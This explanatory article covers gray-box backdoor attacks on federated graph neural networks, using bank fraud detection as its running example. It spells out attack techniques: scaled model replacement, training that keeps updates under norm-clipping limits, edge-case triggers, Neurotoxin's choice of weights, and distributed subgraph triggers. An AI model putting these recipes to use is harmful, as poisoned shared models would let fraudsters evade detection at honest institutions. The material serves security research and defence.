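# Poisoned model updates in federated learning: gray-box backdoor attacks on graph neural networks

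## What is a gray-box backdoor attack on a federated graph model?

Federated learning lets several parties, called clients, train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting numbers, called a model update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into one shared global model and sends it back to the clients. Because clients never share their records, nobody else can check them. A dishonest client can therefore train its copy on doctored examples, or alter the update directly, until the global model learns a backdoor, which is a hidden rule to give the answer the attacker wants whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. The attack is called "gray-box" because the attacker can see the global model and its own data but not the other clients' data.

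Suppose the clients are banks that want to detect fraud together. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) use this case to motivate their work in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*. In their example, an outside provider trains a model to flag anomalous customers for a group of financial institutions, which can't share customer data because of competition and privacy rules. Swift (2025), the member-owned cooperative for financial messaging, tested a similar arrangement with 13 institutions. Its federated model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. However, the ten million transactions were artificial, and Swift did not give the model's architecture in its announcement, so the trials support the use of federated learning by banks but don't show whether it works with graph models. In *Pricing Cross-Bank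 Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) trained graph models to detect money laundering across as many as 32 simulated groups of banks. Their data were also synthetic, and they describe validation at real banks as still open.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current global model, a long list of weights $w_t$, to the banks taking part.
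2. Each bank $k$ starts from $w_t$ and improves it on its own labelled customers by gradient descent, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. Here $b$ is a small batch of examples, $\ell$ measures the model's error on them, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
3. Each bank uploads its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$, or their difference from $w_t$.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the result is the global model for the next round.

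The default averaging formula is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it at Google with phones in mind:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

$K$ is the number of clients, $n_k$ is the number of training examples at client $k$, and $n$ is the total number of examples. If three banks hold 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 examples, the smallest bank's weights make up a tenth of the average. Research on attacks often uses a plain average instead. *More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first study of backdoors in federated graph models, does this too. Under a plain average, the smallest bank's weights make up a third of the result, which helps the attacker if that bank is the malicious client.

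McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two digit-recognition models. When the models started from different random weights, the average performed badly. When they started from the same weights and trained on different data, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg provides this common starting point in every round because all clients download the same $w_t$. The attacker downloads it too, so it always knows the exact weights from which the honest clients started.

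The banks' data will also differ in kind. Much of the theory of distributed training assumes that each client holds a random sample of all the data, so its local error equals the overall error on average. Data that break this assumption are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and they can make a client's local error an arbitrarily bad estimate of the overall error. *2SFGL* (2023), which proposes a protocol for graph-based fraud detection, describes the graphs of different clients as likely to be highly non-IID. A bank for farmers and a bank for importers will send quite different updates even if both are honest, so a server that rejects every unusual update as malicious will discard good ones.

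### What the graph model computes

In a transaction graph the nodes are accounts and the edges are payments. Accounts and payments can both carry features, such as the age of an account or the amount of a payment. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a list of numbers for every node, its representation, out of the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of backdoors in such networks, write one layer as

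$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\!\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

where $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of account $v$ after $l$ layers (at layer 0, its raw features) and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $\phi$ combines the neighbours' numbers with the account's own, for example by taking a mean or a maximum. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The matrices are what the banks train and upload.

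After one layer, an account's representation reflects its direct trading partners, and after two layers it also reflects their partners. In a network with $L$ layers, a change to one account can shift the representation of every account within $L$ steps, so an attacker can affect the model's output for an account without changing that account.

The model uses the node representations differently depending on the task. In graph classification, a "readout" function pools the representations of all nodes in a graph, for instance by summing them, and the model assigns one label to the whole graph. In the bank example of Yang, Li and colleagues, each graph is one customer's transaction record, and each bank holds many such graphs. In node classification, each bank holds one large piece of the payment network, and the model labels every account in it. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023),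 a benchmark of backdoor attacks, tests these two settings separately. There is also edge classification, which Losavio and colleagues use to label individual payments. Unless otherwise noted, the running example is graph classification, so each customer is one graph labeled "fraudulent" or "legitimate".

Losavio and colleagues found that when a payment network was split between groups of banks, detectors trained by each group alone became nearly useless as the number of groups grew. FedAvg didn't fix this as long as the banks discarded payments between groups. Most of the gain came from keeping those payments, which the banks at both ends already have on record.

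### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that contain the trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. In the bank example, the trigger could be a few extra accounts with a particular arrangement of payments among them, and the target label, which is the output the attacker wants, would be "legitimate". The model would then label a money launderer's transaction graph "legitimate" if it contained the trigger. Triggers on graphs range from random subgraphs to patterns that a second neural network tailors to each graph.

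The attacker wants two things at once. Write $f$ for the trained model, $x$ for an input with true label $y$, $\Delta$ for the trigger and $y_t$ for the target label:

$$f(x + \Delta) = y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) = y$$

The plus sign means inserting the trigger into the graph. Without the second condition, the banks would notice that their detector had stopped working and retrain it.

Each condition has its own score. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), a study of image backdoors in federated learning, defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the fraction of trigger-carrying test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Yang, Li and colleagues call these two scores "backdoor accuracy" and "main task accuracy". The *Bkd-FedGNN* benchmark also splits the success rate in two, with one rate for the malicious clients'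 data and a "transferred" rate for the honest clients' data. The transferred rate matters more to the other banks because it measures whether the backdoor works on their customers.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate are easy to misread in fraud detection. If 2 customers in 100 are fraudsters, a useless model that passes everybody has a clean accuracy of 98%. With "legitimate" as the target label, it also has an attack success rate of 100%, even though nobody has attacked it. A fair test would apply the trigger only to fraudulent customers and compare how many of them the model passes with and without it. Losavio and colleagues score their detectors by F1 on the illicit class, which combines the share of illicit payments caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so a model that never raises an alarm scores zero.

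### Three levels of access

Security researchers classify attackers by how much access they have to the system. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters, architecture and training process, as an insider or a contractor hired to train the model would. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, but may also have some of the training samples. A gray-box attacker has partial access, such as a participant who submits poisoned updates in federated learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes similar distinctions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. One of its gray-box variants is an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. A malicious bank is in almost the same position, except that it knows its own share of the data.

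Other papers on graph attacks use "gray-box" to mean almost the reverse. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020), a typical gray-box attacker cannot see the model's parameters but has the training labels, and uses them to train a substitute model to practise on. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) makes the same assumption. A bank in a federation doesn't need a substitute, because the server sends it the real model every round.

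Even in federated learning, whether a malicious client has to build a substitute model depends on the arrangement. *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Against Vertical Federated Graph Learning* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2024) studies the "vertical" arrangement, in which clients hold different features of the same customers and only the server holds the part of the model that makes the final decision. A malicious client there does need a substitute. The banks here are in the "horizontal" arrangement, in which they have different customers but the same kinds of features, and each holds the complete model. Success rates from "gray-box" papers that rely on a substitute model are therefore weak evidence of what a malicious bank could do.

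### What the attacker knows, can do and cannot do

The federated graph papers assume much the same position for their attackers. Yang, Li and colleagues do so, as does the more recent *Hide and Find* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

- The attacker knows its own graphs and labels, and it receives the global model during training. Xu and colleagues let it know the number of clients, the model's structure and the server's formula for combining updates as well.
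- It can insert triggers into its own training graphs, usually changing their labels too, and it can do so in every round.
- It may control several clients. Xu and colleagues put no upper limit on the number, and some of their experiments give the attacker a majority.
- Once the model is in use, it can put the trigger into the inputs that it wants misclassified. NIST points out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and test data. In the bank example, somebody has to make the payments that form the pattern.
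- It cannot read or change other clients' data, interfere with their training, or alter the server's calculation.

The papers assume that the server is honest but has little information about how clients train. Xu and colleagues note that existing federated learning frameworks have no function for verifying that a client has trained correctly.

The attacker can alter its own training data, which are part of what the global model learns from, but it never touches the other clients' data, which may be nearly all the data there is. So these attacks work "without controlling the training data", as people sometimes say, only in a limited sense.

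For banks, even the limited sense is hard to apply, because a payment between customers of two banks appears in both banks' records. A malicious bank that edits only its own copy stays within the rules above, but one that arranges real payments to accounts at another bank puts part of its trigger into that bank's graph. Such overlaps arise in node classification, where Liu and colleagues found in their benchmark that attacks succeeded more often as the overlap between clients grew. They suspect that shared nodes and the edges across them help the backdoor reach honest clients.

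### Poisoned data and poisoned models

A malicious bank can produce a harmful update in two ways. In data poisoning, it edits its own examples and then follows the server's training procedure. In model poisoning, it changes the training procedure or edits the weights before sending them, for example by scaling up the update so that its effect survives averaging.

The server receives a list of weights whether the attacker poisons its training data or its model update, so the attacker could directly send any update it can produce by editing data. For this reason, *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), a survey, treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), an early paper on model poisoning, had already made this point for mislabelled training data. Data poisoning probably can't produce every update that model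 poisoning can, since an attacker can write down weights that no training run on plausible data would reach.

Data poisoning looks weaker than model poisoning. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) states, with some hedging, that one client can compromise a whole training process through model poisoning, while seriously damaging performance through data alone may take many clients. That comparison is about making the model worse overall, so it may not apply to a backdoor, which leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged.

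Much of the work on federated graph models uses data poisoning anyway. Xu and colleagues chose it because they take model poisoning to mean multiplying the weights by large factors, which aggregation rules built to resist malicious clients can detect. The *Bkd-FedGNN* benchmark also uses data poisoning, partly because it doesn't require tampering with the learning process, so people without much expertise can do it. The attacker might not need to run a client. According to the *Field Guide*, influence over how a client collects its data is enough, so a fraud ring that banks with an honest member of the federation could in principle poison that member's update. The ring would never see the global model, though, so it would have less than the gray-box access described above.

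## How does one client's update put a backdoor into the shared model?

Averaging dilutes a lone attacker's update. Under a plain average over $n$ clients ($n$ now counts clients, not training examples), each update makes up $1/n$ of the new global model. Suppose ten banks share a model with a single weight, currently 1.0, and the backdoor works once that weight reaches 1.6. The malicious bank trains on poisoned data and sends 1.6. If the nine honest banks all send 1.0, the average is 1.06. Only a tenth of the attacker's change remains, and the honest banks may undo that in the next round.

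In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that when their attacker only poisoned its data, this dilution cancelled most of its contribution, and it had to take part often to make even slow progress. Dilution is milder among banks than among phones. Each of the 13 institutions in Swift's trial would make up a thirteenth of a plain average, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues averaged 100 clients per round in their larger experiment.

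### Replacing the model in a single round

An attacker that knows how much the average will shrink its change can enlarge the change beforehand. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In their setting the server picks $m$ of the $n$ clients in each round and computes

$$G' = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G)$$

where $G$ is the current global model, $G'$ is the next one and $L_i$ is the model that client $i$ sends back. Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the server moves towards the clients' models (it is not the step size of local training, which had the same symbol above). With $\eta = n/m$ the formula is a plain average of the $m$ models.

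The attacker, client $m$, wants $G'$ to equal a backdoored model $X$ that it has trained itself. Putting $X$ on the left and solving for the attacker's own submission gives

$$L_m = G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(L_i - G)$$

The attacker can't see the last term, which consists of the other clients' changes. But once the model has nearly converged, those changes roughly cancel, and dropping them leaves

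$$L_m \approx G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G)$$

In the example, all ten banks take part and $\eta = 1$, so the malicious bank sends $1.0 + 10 \times 0.6 = 7.0$. The server averages nine values of 1.0 and one of 7.0, and gets the target of 1.6. If the honest banks were still learning and sent 1.5 each, the average would be 2.05, which overshoots the target. The attack therefore works best late in training.

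A gray-box attacker has $G$ but may not know $n$ or $\eta$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the attacker can estimate the scaling factor by trial over several rounds, and they found that factors well below $n/\eta$ still gave high backdoor accuracy. Under FedAvg's weighted average, an attacker may be able to gain influence even more simply by exaggerating its number of training examples. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that re-tests many of these attacks, uses a plain average to rule this out.

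Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried model replacement on two simulated federations. One had 100 clients, ten of them in each round, and classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. The other federation predicted the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users, and the attacker wanted it to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". These triggers are natural features of the input, so nobody has to add them when the model is in use.

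After one client sent a single scaled update, backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% in both federations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the main task was unaffected. Data poisoning in a single round failed. The researchers also let the attacker control a fixed share of clients and act whenever the server picked one. For images, controlling 1% of clients then worked as well as controlling 20% did with data poisoning. For word prediction, eight clients out of about 80,000 were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. The researchers say in one place that data poisoning would need 400 clients, and in another that it would need 2.5% of clients (about 2,000).

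The image result is narrow, both because only the attacker had training photographs with the trigger feature and because the test set for each backdoor consisted of 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs.

The weakness of model replacement is that it needs a large update. In the ten-bank example, the malicious bank moves the weight by 6.0 while the others don't move it at all, so a server that measures each update's length (its norm) would easily detect the attack. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates had a length below 2. Shrinking every update longer than 3 to a length of 3 stopped an attacker who took part in every round, with almost no effect on performance on the main task.

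Bagdasaryan and colleagues raised two objections to this kind of defence. Honest clients with unusual data also send unusual updates, and many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The second objection is somewhat weaker now. In 2019, Sun and colleagues wrote that efficient cryptographic proofs that an update is short enough were a matter for research, but *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs as an efficient way to enforce a length limit.

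### Small pushes over many rounds

An attacker that takes part repeatedly doesn't need one enormous update, but its success depends on how much of the shift honest training undoes. Suppose the malicious bank sends 1.6 in every round, without scaling. If training on the honest banks' data doesn't change the weight, they send back the value they received, and the shared weight climbs to 1.06, 1.11 and 1.16, reaching 1.39 after ten rounds. If the honest banks instead undo half of the shift each round, the weight levels off at about 1.11.

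Early experiments disagree about how often the attacker has to participate, probably because they differ in whether honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the attacker's inputs. Sun and colleagues tried to make the model read 7s handwritten by 30 chosen people as 1s, and they let honest clients hold some of the same 7s with correct labels. An attacker in every round corresponded to 3.3% of clients being malicious, and one in every tenth round to 0.33%. The attack weakened once the malicious share fell below 1%, and they concluded that reasonable success needs many attackers. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) varied the attacker's participation from every round to one round in a hundred, with no correctly labelled examples of the attacker's inputs among the honest clients' data. Rare participation slowed the attack, but it still succeeded if training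 went on long enough.

Dao and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their attacker controlled 10% of the clients and began attacking after the model had converged. It either sent scaled updates in a single round or sent ordinary poisoned updates over 300 rounds, whenever the server picked its clients. The table gives the attack success rates for a fixed trigger pattern, with and without a limit on the length of updates.

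| Attack | Data | No limit | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, scaled | CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| One round, scaled | Handwriting | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Many rounds, unscaled | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Many rounds, unscaled | Handwriting | 65.2% | 66.9% |

The limit completely stops the single-round attack but does almost nothing against the slow attack. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also treats model replacement as effective but less realistic than repeated updates, though it warns that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade between rounds. A realistic attacker therefore stays in the federation, as a member bank would.

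### Training under a limit on distance

Poisoned training can carry a client's model further from $G$ than honest training would, even without scaling. An attacker that wants to stay inconspicuous can limit this distance while it trains. In projected gradient descent, the method that Wang and colleagues used, the attacker periodically checks how far its weights $w$ have moved. If they are more than $r$ away from the global model, it pulls them straight back to that distance:

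$$w \leftarrow G + r\,\frac{w - G}{\lVert w - G\rVert}$$

The attacker then continues training from there, so it finds the best backdoor it can within the limit, rather than a strong one that the server later weakens. Sun and colleagues combined this approach with scaling. Their attacker trained within a very small distance so that the update stayed within the server's limit even after it was scaled up.

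Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a softer version, which they call constrain-and-scale. Their attacker minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term is the model's error on a mixture of clean and backdoored examples. The second measures how abnormal the model would look to the server, by length or any other test the attacker knows about. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

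There is a theoretical reason to think that a short update can be enough. Wang and colleagues proved a result for fully connected networks, on the condition that the activations of the inputs at some layer are linearly independent. Suppose that changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ to a set of inputs would make the model give the attacker's labels. Then a change to that one layer's weights can produce the same labels for the unmodified inputs, and its size is at most

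$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D|}}{\rho}$$

where $|D|$ is the number of inputs in the backdoor and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the layer's activation matrix. Since ordinary networks are easy to fool with small input changes, small weight changes can often hold a backdoor. The bound grows with $|D|$, which fits the finding of Sun and colleagues that the attack got harder as they increased the number of people whose 7s it had to cover from 10 to 50.

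Fenaux and colleagues argue that a malicious update can also be too short. They classify attacks by the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. A server can easily detect a large distance, they argue, and can easily remove the effect of a small one by further training on a little clean data, so an attacker has to aim for a distance in between. With no defence, a single malicious client out of 20 reached a success rate of 99.6% on CIFAR-10. With a limit on update length, it still reached 90.5% by scaling each update to exactly the permitted length. Their attacker sees every honest update before sending its own, which is much more than gray-box access, but scaling updates to the limit requires knowing only the limit.

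### Rare inputs

The attacker can also choose a backdoor that honest clients are unlikely to notice or correct. Wang and colleagues define an edge-case set as a set of inputs that each have probability at most $p$ under the data distribution, for some small $p > 0$. These inputs are real, and an unattacked model would normally get them right, but very few clients have them.

They built one such backdoor for each of five tasks:

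- photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, labelled "truck" (200 clients, 10 per round);
- 7s from old Swedish church records, labelled "1" (3,383 clients, 30 per round);
- people in traditional dress, with an unrelated label (1,000 clients, 10 per round);
- favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled negative (1,948 clients, 10 per round);
- sentences about Athens, completed with a negative word (80,000 clients, 100 per round).

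In Wang and colleagues' experiments, data poisoning alone was often enough to plant a backdoor, which it had not been for Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The attacker had to mix rare examples with ordinary ones, because using too few rare examples, or only rare examples, gave a weak backdoor. Larger models were easier to backdoor than smaller ones. Wang and colleagues report that the attacks work when the attacker controls 0.5–1% of clients, and they proved that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard in general.

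To test whether rarity was the cause, they gave honest clients some of the rare examples with the correct labels. The backdoor weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share of these examples grew, but it was still fairly strong when they held half. On this evidence, an attacker at a bank would do best to choose a kind of customer that other banks almost never see.

Dao and colleagues found that whether edge-case attacks outperform a fixed trigger pattern depends on the data. On handwriting, the edge-case attack succeeded 91.6% of the time and stayed above 50% for 198 rounds after the attacker left, compared with 65.2% and 48 rounds for the fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern did better, succeeding 58.2% of the time compared with 46.6% for the edge-case attack. They still judge edge-case backdoors more persistent in general. Their count of rounds can't confirm this for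 CIFAR-10, because it includes only rounds above 50% and the edge-case attack barely reached that level.

### Weights that honest clients seldom change

The attacker can choose where in the model to put the backdoor, as well as which inputs to use. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) observed in *Neurotoxin* that a small fraction of the weights accounts for most of the change in an honest update. A backdoor that relies on those weights won't last, because honest clients keep overwriting them.

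The gray-box attacker compares the last two global models to find the weights that changed most in the previous round, assuming that honest clients will change them again. It then trains on its poisoned data as usual but removes any change to those weights, so the backdoor has to form in the other weights.

Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its accuracy stays above 50% after the attacker leaves. They used ten language and image tasks, mostly with ten devices per round, one of which was malicious in rounds when the attacker took part. The server limited the length of updates throughout. In a next-word task on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 67. With a trigger of one common word, the lifespans were 32 and 122 rounds. With 100 devices per round, they were 56 and 154, even though the attacker had sent only 150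 of the 300,000 updates. However, Neurotoxin's backdoors were more sensitive to random noise. A small amount added by the server cut their lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13.

Dao and colleagues raise two doubts about these results. First, Zhang and colleagues used the same poisoned dataset for training and testing, so some of the measured accuracy may be memorisation. Second, the benefit depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset. When each had its own data, they chose different weights to avoid, and together they spread the backdoor into weights that honest clients use. Several colluding banks with different customers would have this problem unless they pooled their poisoned examples, but a single malicious bank would not.

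In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a federation closer in size to a group of banks. Four agencies trained a detector of crimes and accidents in surveillance video, and all four took part in every round. One of them relabelled its low-light incidents as normal and confined its update to the weights that had changed least. When it attacked continuously, the model missed 77.1% of low-light incidents at the peak, but clean accuracy dropped by 7.5 percentage points. When it attacked only in some rounds, the miss rate reached 56.7% and clean accuracy dropped by 1.7 points, which is within the normal fluctuation of such training. The malicious agency held 38% of the clients' data, so its update was diluted far less than those of the attackers in the earlier experiments.

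After the intermittent attack ended, the model missed more than 25% of low-light incidents in an average of 336 later rounds, compared with 301 for the continuous attack. These numbers probably overstate the backdoor's persistence. Kaur and colleagues also report that the rate fell below 25% for good after an average of 120 rounds, which fits the other figure only if the 120-round measure smooths over fluctuations between rounds. An unattacked model would also miss some incidents in poor light, and their measure counts those misses as successful attacks.

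### Why honest training doesn't remove the backdoor

An honest bank trains the model to make fewer errors on its own customers. If none of its customers' graphs contain the trigger, the model's behaviour on triggered graphs doesn't affect the error the bank measures, so gradient descent doesn't correct that behaviour.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, put this into a formula. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference that the attack has made to the global model's weights by round $t$. In the simplest case, where every client takes part and makes one training step per round, the difference develops after the attacker leaves approximately as

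$$\delta_t = \sum_k p_k\,(I - \lambda H_k)\,\delta_{t-1}$$

Here $p_k$ is client $k$'s weight in the average, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the step size of local training. $H_k$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of client $k$'s error, and describes how the client's gradient changes when the weights shift. If $H_k\delta_{t-1} = 0$ for every client, the shift changes no client's gradient and stays in the model indefinitely. In the ten-bank example, this would leave the weight at 1.6. If $\lambda H_k = 0.5$ instead, the weight falls to 1.3, then 1.15, and soon approaches 1.0. In experiments on pictures of clothing, the product of the Hessian and the shift was close to zero when the attack was effective.

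This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who describe backdoors as temporary unless the attacker keeps renewing them, but the formula is consistent with both. Honest clients may have no triggered examples, but their ordinary tasks use many of the same weights, and changing those weights can damage the backdoor by accident. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted near convergence tended to last, while those planted early in training disappeared quickly because honest updates were still large and pointed in the same direction. Their word-prediction backdoors also lasted longer when the trigger sentences were rare. Word representations made up 94% of that model's weights, and clients changed only the representations of words in their own data.

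Honest data can also counteract a trigger indirectly. A car with a trigger pattern on it still looks like a car, and every correctly labelled car strengthens the link between a car's features and the right label. Dao and colleagues give this as the reason fixed trigger patterns fade. They also found that a high server learning rate let the backdoor in faster and removed it faster once the attacker had stopped.

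It is less clear which kind of trigger lasts longest. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes adjusting the trigger during training to make the backdoor task more distinct from the main task, and reports high durability. But in tests by Dao and colleagues, the most durable backdoors came from triggers optimised to resemble natural features of the target class, which honest training does not tend to remove. One of these attacks kept a success rate above 50% for essentially all of the 300 rounds after the attacker left. On CIFAR-10, though, such triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so much of that lasting success may not be due to a backdoor.

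## How are triggers designed for graphs spread over many clients?

Much of the evidence on how long backdoors last comes from images, where a trigger can have a fixed position. Xu and colleagues adapted their graph attack from one that Xie and colleagues used on image classifiers. Xie and colleagues' trigger was a small square in the top left corner of each picture. They cut it into four parts and gave one to each of four malicious clients. None of these clients trained on the whole square, but the whole square activated the backdoor after training.

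A graph's nodes have no fixed order, so an attacker can't place a trigger at a set position, as they could in the top left corner of an image. A bank, for example, can list the accounts in a customer's transaction graph in any order, so a trigger can't be defined as "the first four accounts". Each order gives a different table of connections for the same graph, but a GNN that sums or averages over neighbours produces the same output for all of them.

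Graphs also vary in size. Xu and colleagues later tested their attacks on networks of film actors, which have 20 nodes and 97 edges on average, and on networks of scientific collaborators, which have 74 nodes and 2,458 edges. A four-node trigger would cover a fifth of the average film network but only about a twentieth of the average collaboration network.

A graph trigger can change both features and edges, while an image trigger changes the colours of some pixels but not which pixels are next to each other. Every new edge lets two nodes pass information to each other. Xu and colleagues argue that even a small structural change makes a graph quite unlike the original, whereas a picture with a few altered pixels still looks much the same.

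### Random subgraphs

The simplest graph trigger is a small subgraph with an unusual pattern of connections. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020) introduced this kind of attack, which later papers call SBA. An obvious choice would be a complete subgraph, in which every node connects to every other, but a defender could simply search for complete subgraphs if they are rare in clean data. SBA uses a random subgraph instead. Its density is the share of possible edges that it contains:

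$$\rho = \frac{e}{s(s-1)/2}$$

Here $s$ is the number of nodes in the trigger and $e$ is the number of edges. The attacker generates the subgraph with the Erdős–Rényi model, which connects each pair of nodes with probability $\rho$. Four nodes form six pairs, so a density of 0.5 gives three edges on average.

Xu and colleagues used the same model because earlier work had found it more effective than two other standard ways of generating random graphs. In their experiments, a malicious client poisons its data as follows.

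1. It generates a random subgraph with the chosen size and density.
2. It selects a fixed share of its training graphs, all with labels other than the target label.
3. In each selected graph, it picks $s$ nodes at random and replaces the connections among them with those of the trigger.
4. It gives these graphs the target label and trains on them together with its remaining clean graphs.

This procedure adds no nodes. It does change features, because the only feature of a node in these experiments is its number of neighbours.

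In the bank example, a malicious bank can freely add or delete payments between accounts in its own training records. A money launderer who wants to use the trigger later can add payments but can't cancel past ones. This limit matters little if the graph is sparse, since accounts picked at random will rarely have paid each other.

The triggers in these experiments were large. Xu and colleagues set the size to a fifth of the average graph and the density to 0.8 to model a strong attacker. In NCI1, one of their datasets, the molecules have an average of 30 atoms and 32 bonds. A trigger for this dataset has six atoms and about 12 bonds, whereas six atoms picked at random from such a molecule would share about one bond. Inserting the trigger increases the number of bonds by about a third. A defender who could look at the graphs would probably notice.

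### One combined trigger or several local ones

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of using such subgraphs. In their distributed attack, each malicious client generates its own local trigger and trains only on that trigger, and all malicious clients use the same target label. In their centralised attack, a single malicious client inserts all the local triggers, which together form the global trigger, into each poisoned graph.

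Xie and colleagues cut a whole square into local triggers. Xu and colleagues instead built the global trigger from local ones, because they regard splitting a graph into suitable subgraphs as computationally intractable (NP-hard). As a result, the centralised attacker's trigger grows with the number of malicious clients in the distributed attack it is compared with.

The main experiments had five clients, of which two or three were malicious in the distributed attack. With more clients, each would have had so few graphs that its model overfitted. The three datasets were NCI1, TRIANGLES (45,000 synthetic graphs in ten classes) and a set of 1,113 proteins. The malicious clients attacked in every round without scaling their updates, and each result is the average of ten runs. The researchers tested three common kinds of GNN, which combine the neighbours' numbers differently. GCN weights neighbours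 by how many connections they have, GAT learns a weight for each neighbour, and GraphSAGE offers a choice of functions, such as the mean.

With two malicious clients, the distributed attack roughly matched or beat the centralised one in every case except GCN on TRIANGLES. Its advantage could be large, as for GAT on NCI1, where its success rate was 17.5 percentage points higher with two malicious clients and 20.7 points higher with three. Both attacks were much weaker on TRIANGLES than on the molecule and protein datasets. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model that has to distinguish TRIANGLES's ten classes has less capacity left to learn triggers.

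*Unveiling the Threat* (Xu, Koffas and Picek, 2024) added the two social-network datasets. With two malicious clients, the distributed attack was again stronger for GCN and GAT, by about 10 points for GAT on the film networks. The two attacks were about equally strong for GraphSAGE.

Much of this advantage may come from having more malicious clients rather than from splitting the trigger. In a plain average over five clients, two malicious clients supply 40% of the total and a lone attacker supplies 20%. Since every malicious client poisons the same share of its graphs, the distributed attack also has about twice as much poisoned data. Adding clients dilutes a lone attacker's update further, which alone would produce the result Xu and colleagues found on TRIANGLES with 10 and 20 clients. The distributed attack, which kept the same share of malicious clients, held steady, while the centralised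 attack, still with one client, declined sharply.

A fairer comparison keeps the number of malicious clients the same and changes only their triggers. Xu and colleagues mention such a test, in which the attack was no stronger when all malicious clients used the same local trigger than when each used its own. So the attackers seem to lose nothing by using different triggers. This could make it easier for two dishonest banks to work together, since they would only have to agree on a target label and could each choose their own pattern.

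Clean accuracy usually fell only slightly. On the three original datasets, the drop was mostly around 2 percentage points and never more than 5.8. On the social networks, it was under 5 points in most cases but reached 9.1 in one.

Success depended heavily on the trigger's size and density. For GraphSAGE on TRIANGLES, enlarging the trigger from 15% to 30% of the average graph (from about three nodes to six) raised the distributed attack's success rate from 9% to 80%. Raising the trigger's density from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the success rate from 30.1% to 48.0%. Poisoning a larger share of the training graphs helped less than enlarging the trigger.

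### Why part of a trigger is often enough

In the centralised attack, a single malicious client trained only on graphs containing the whole global trigger. Surprisingly, any one of the local triggers often worked just as well as the global trigger on the finished model. Xie and colleagues had found that local triggers were much less effective than the global trigger for images.

Xu and colleagues tested the malicious client's own model on NCI1 before the server averaged it. The model already responded to each local trigger almost as strongly as to the global one, so averaging didn't cause the similarity. The researchers think the cause is how far apart the local triggers are. In the image attack, the parts of the square were less than three pixels apart, and the model learned them as one pattern. In a graph, each local trigger is placed on randomly chosen nodes, often far from the others,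 and the model learns them separately.

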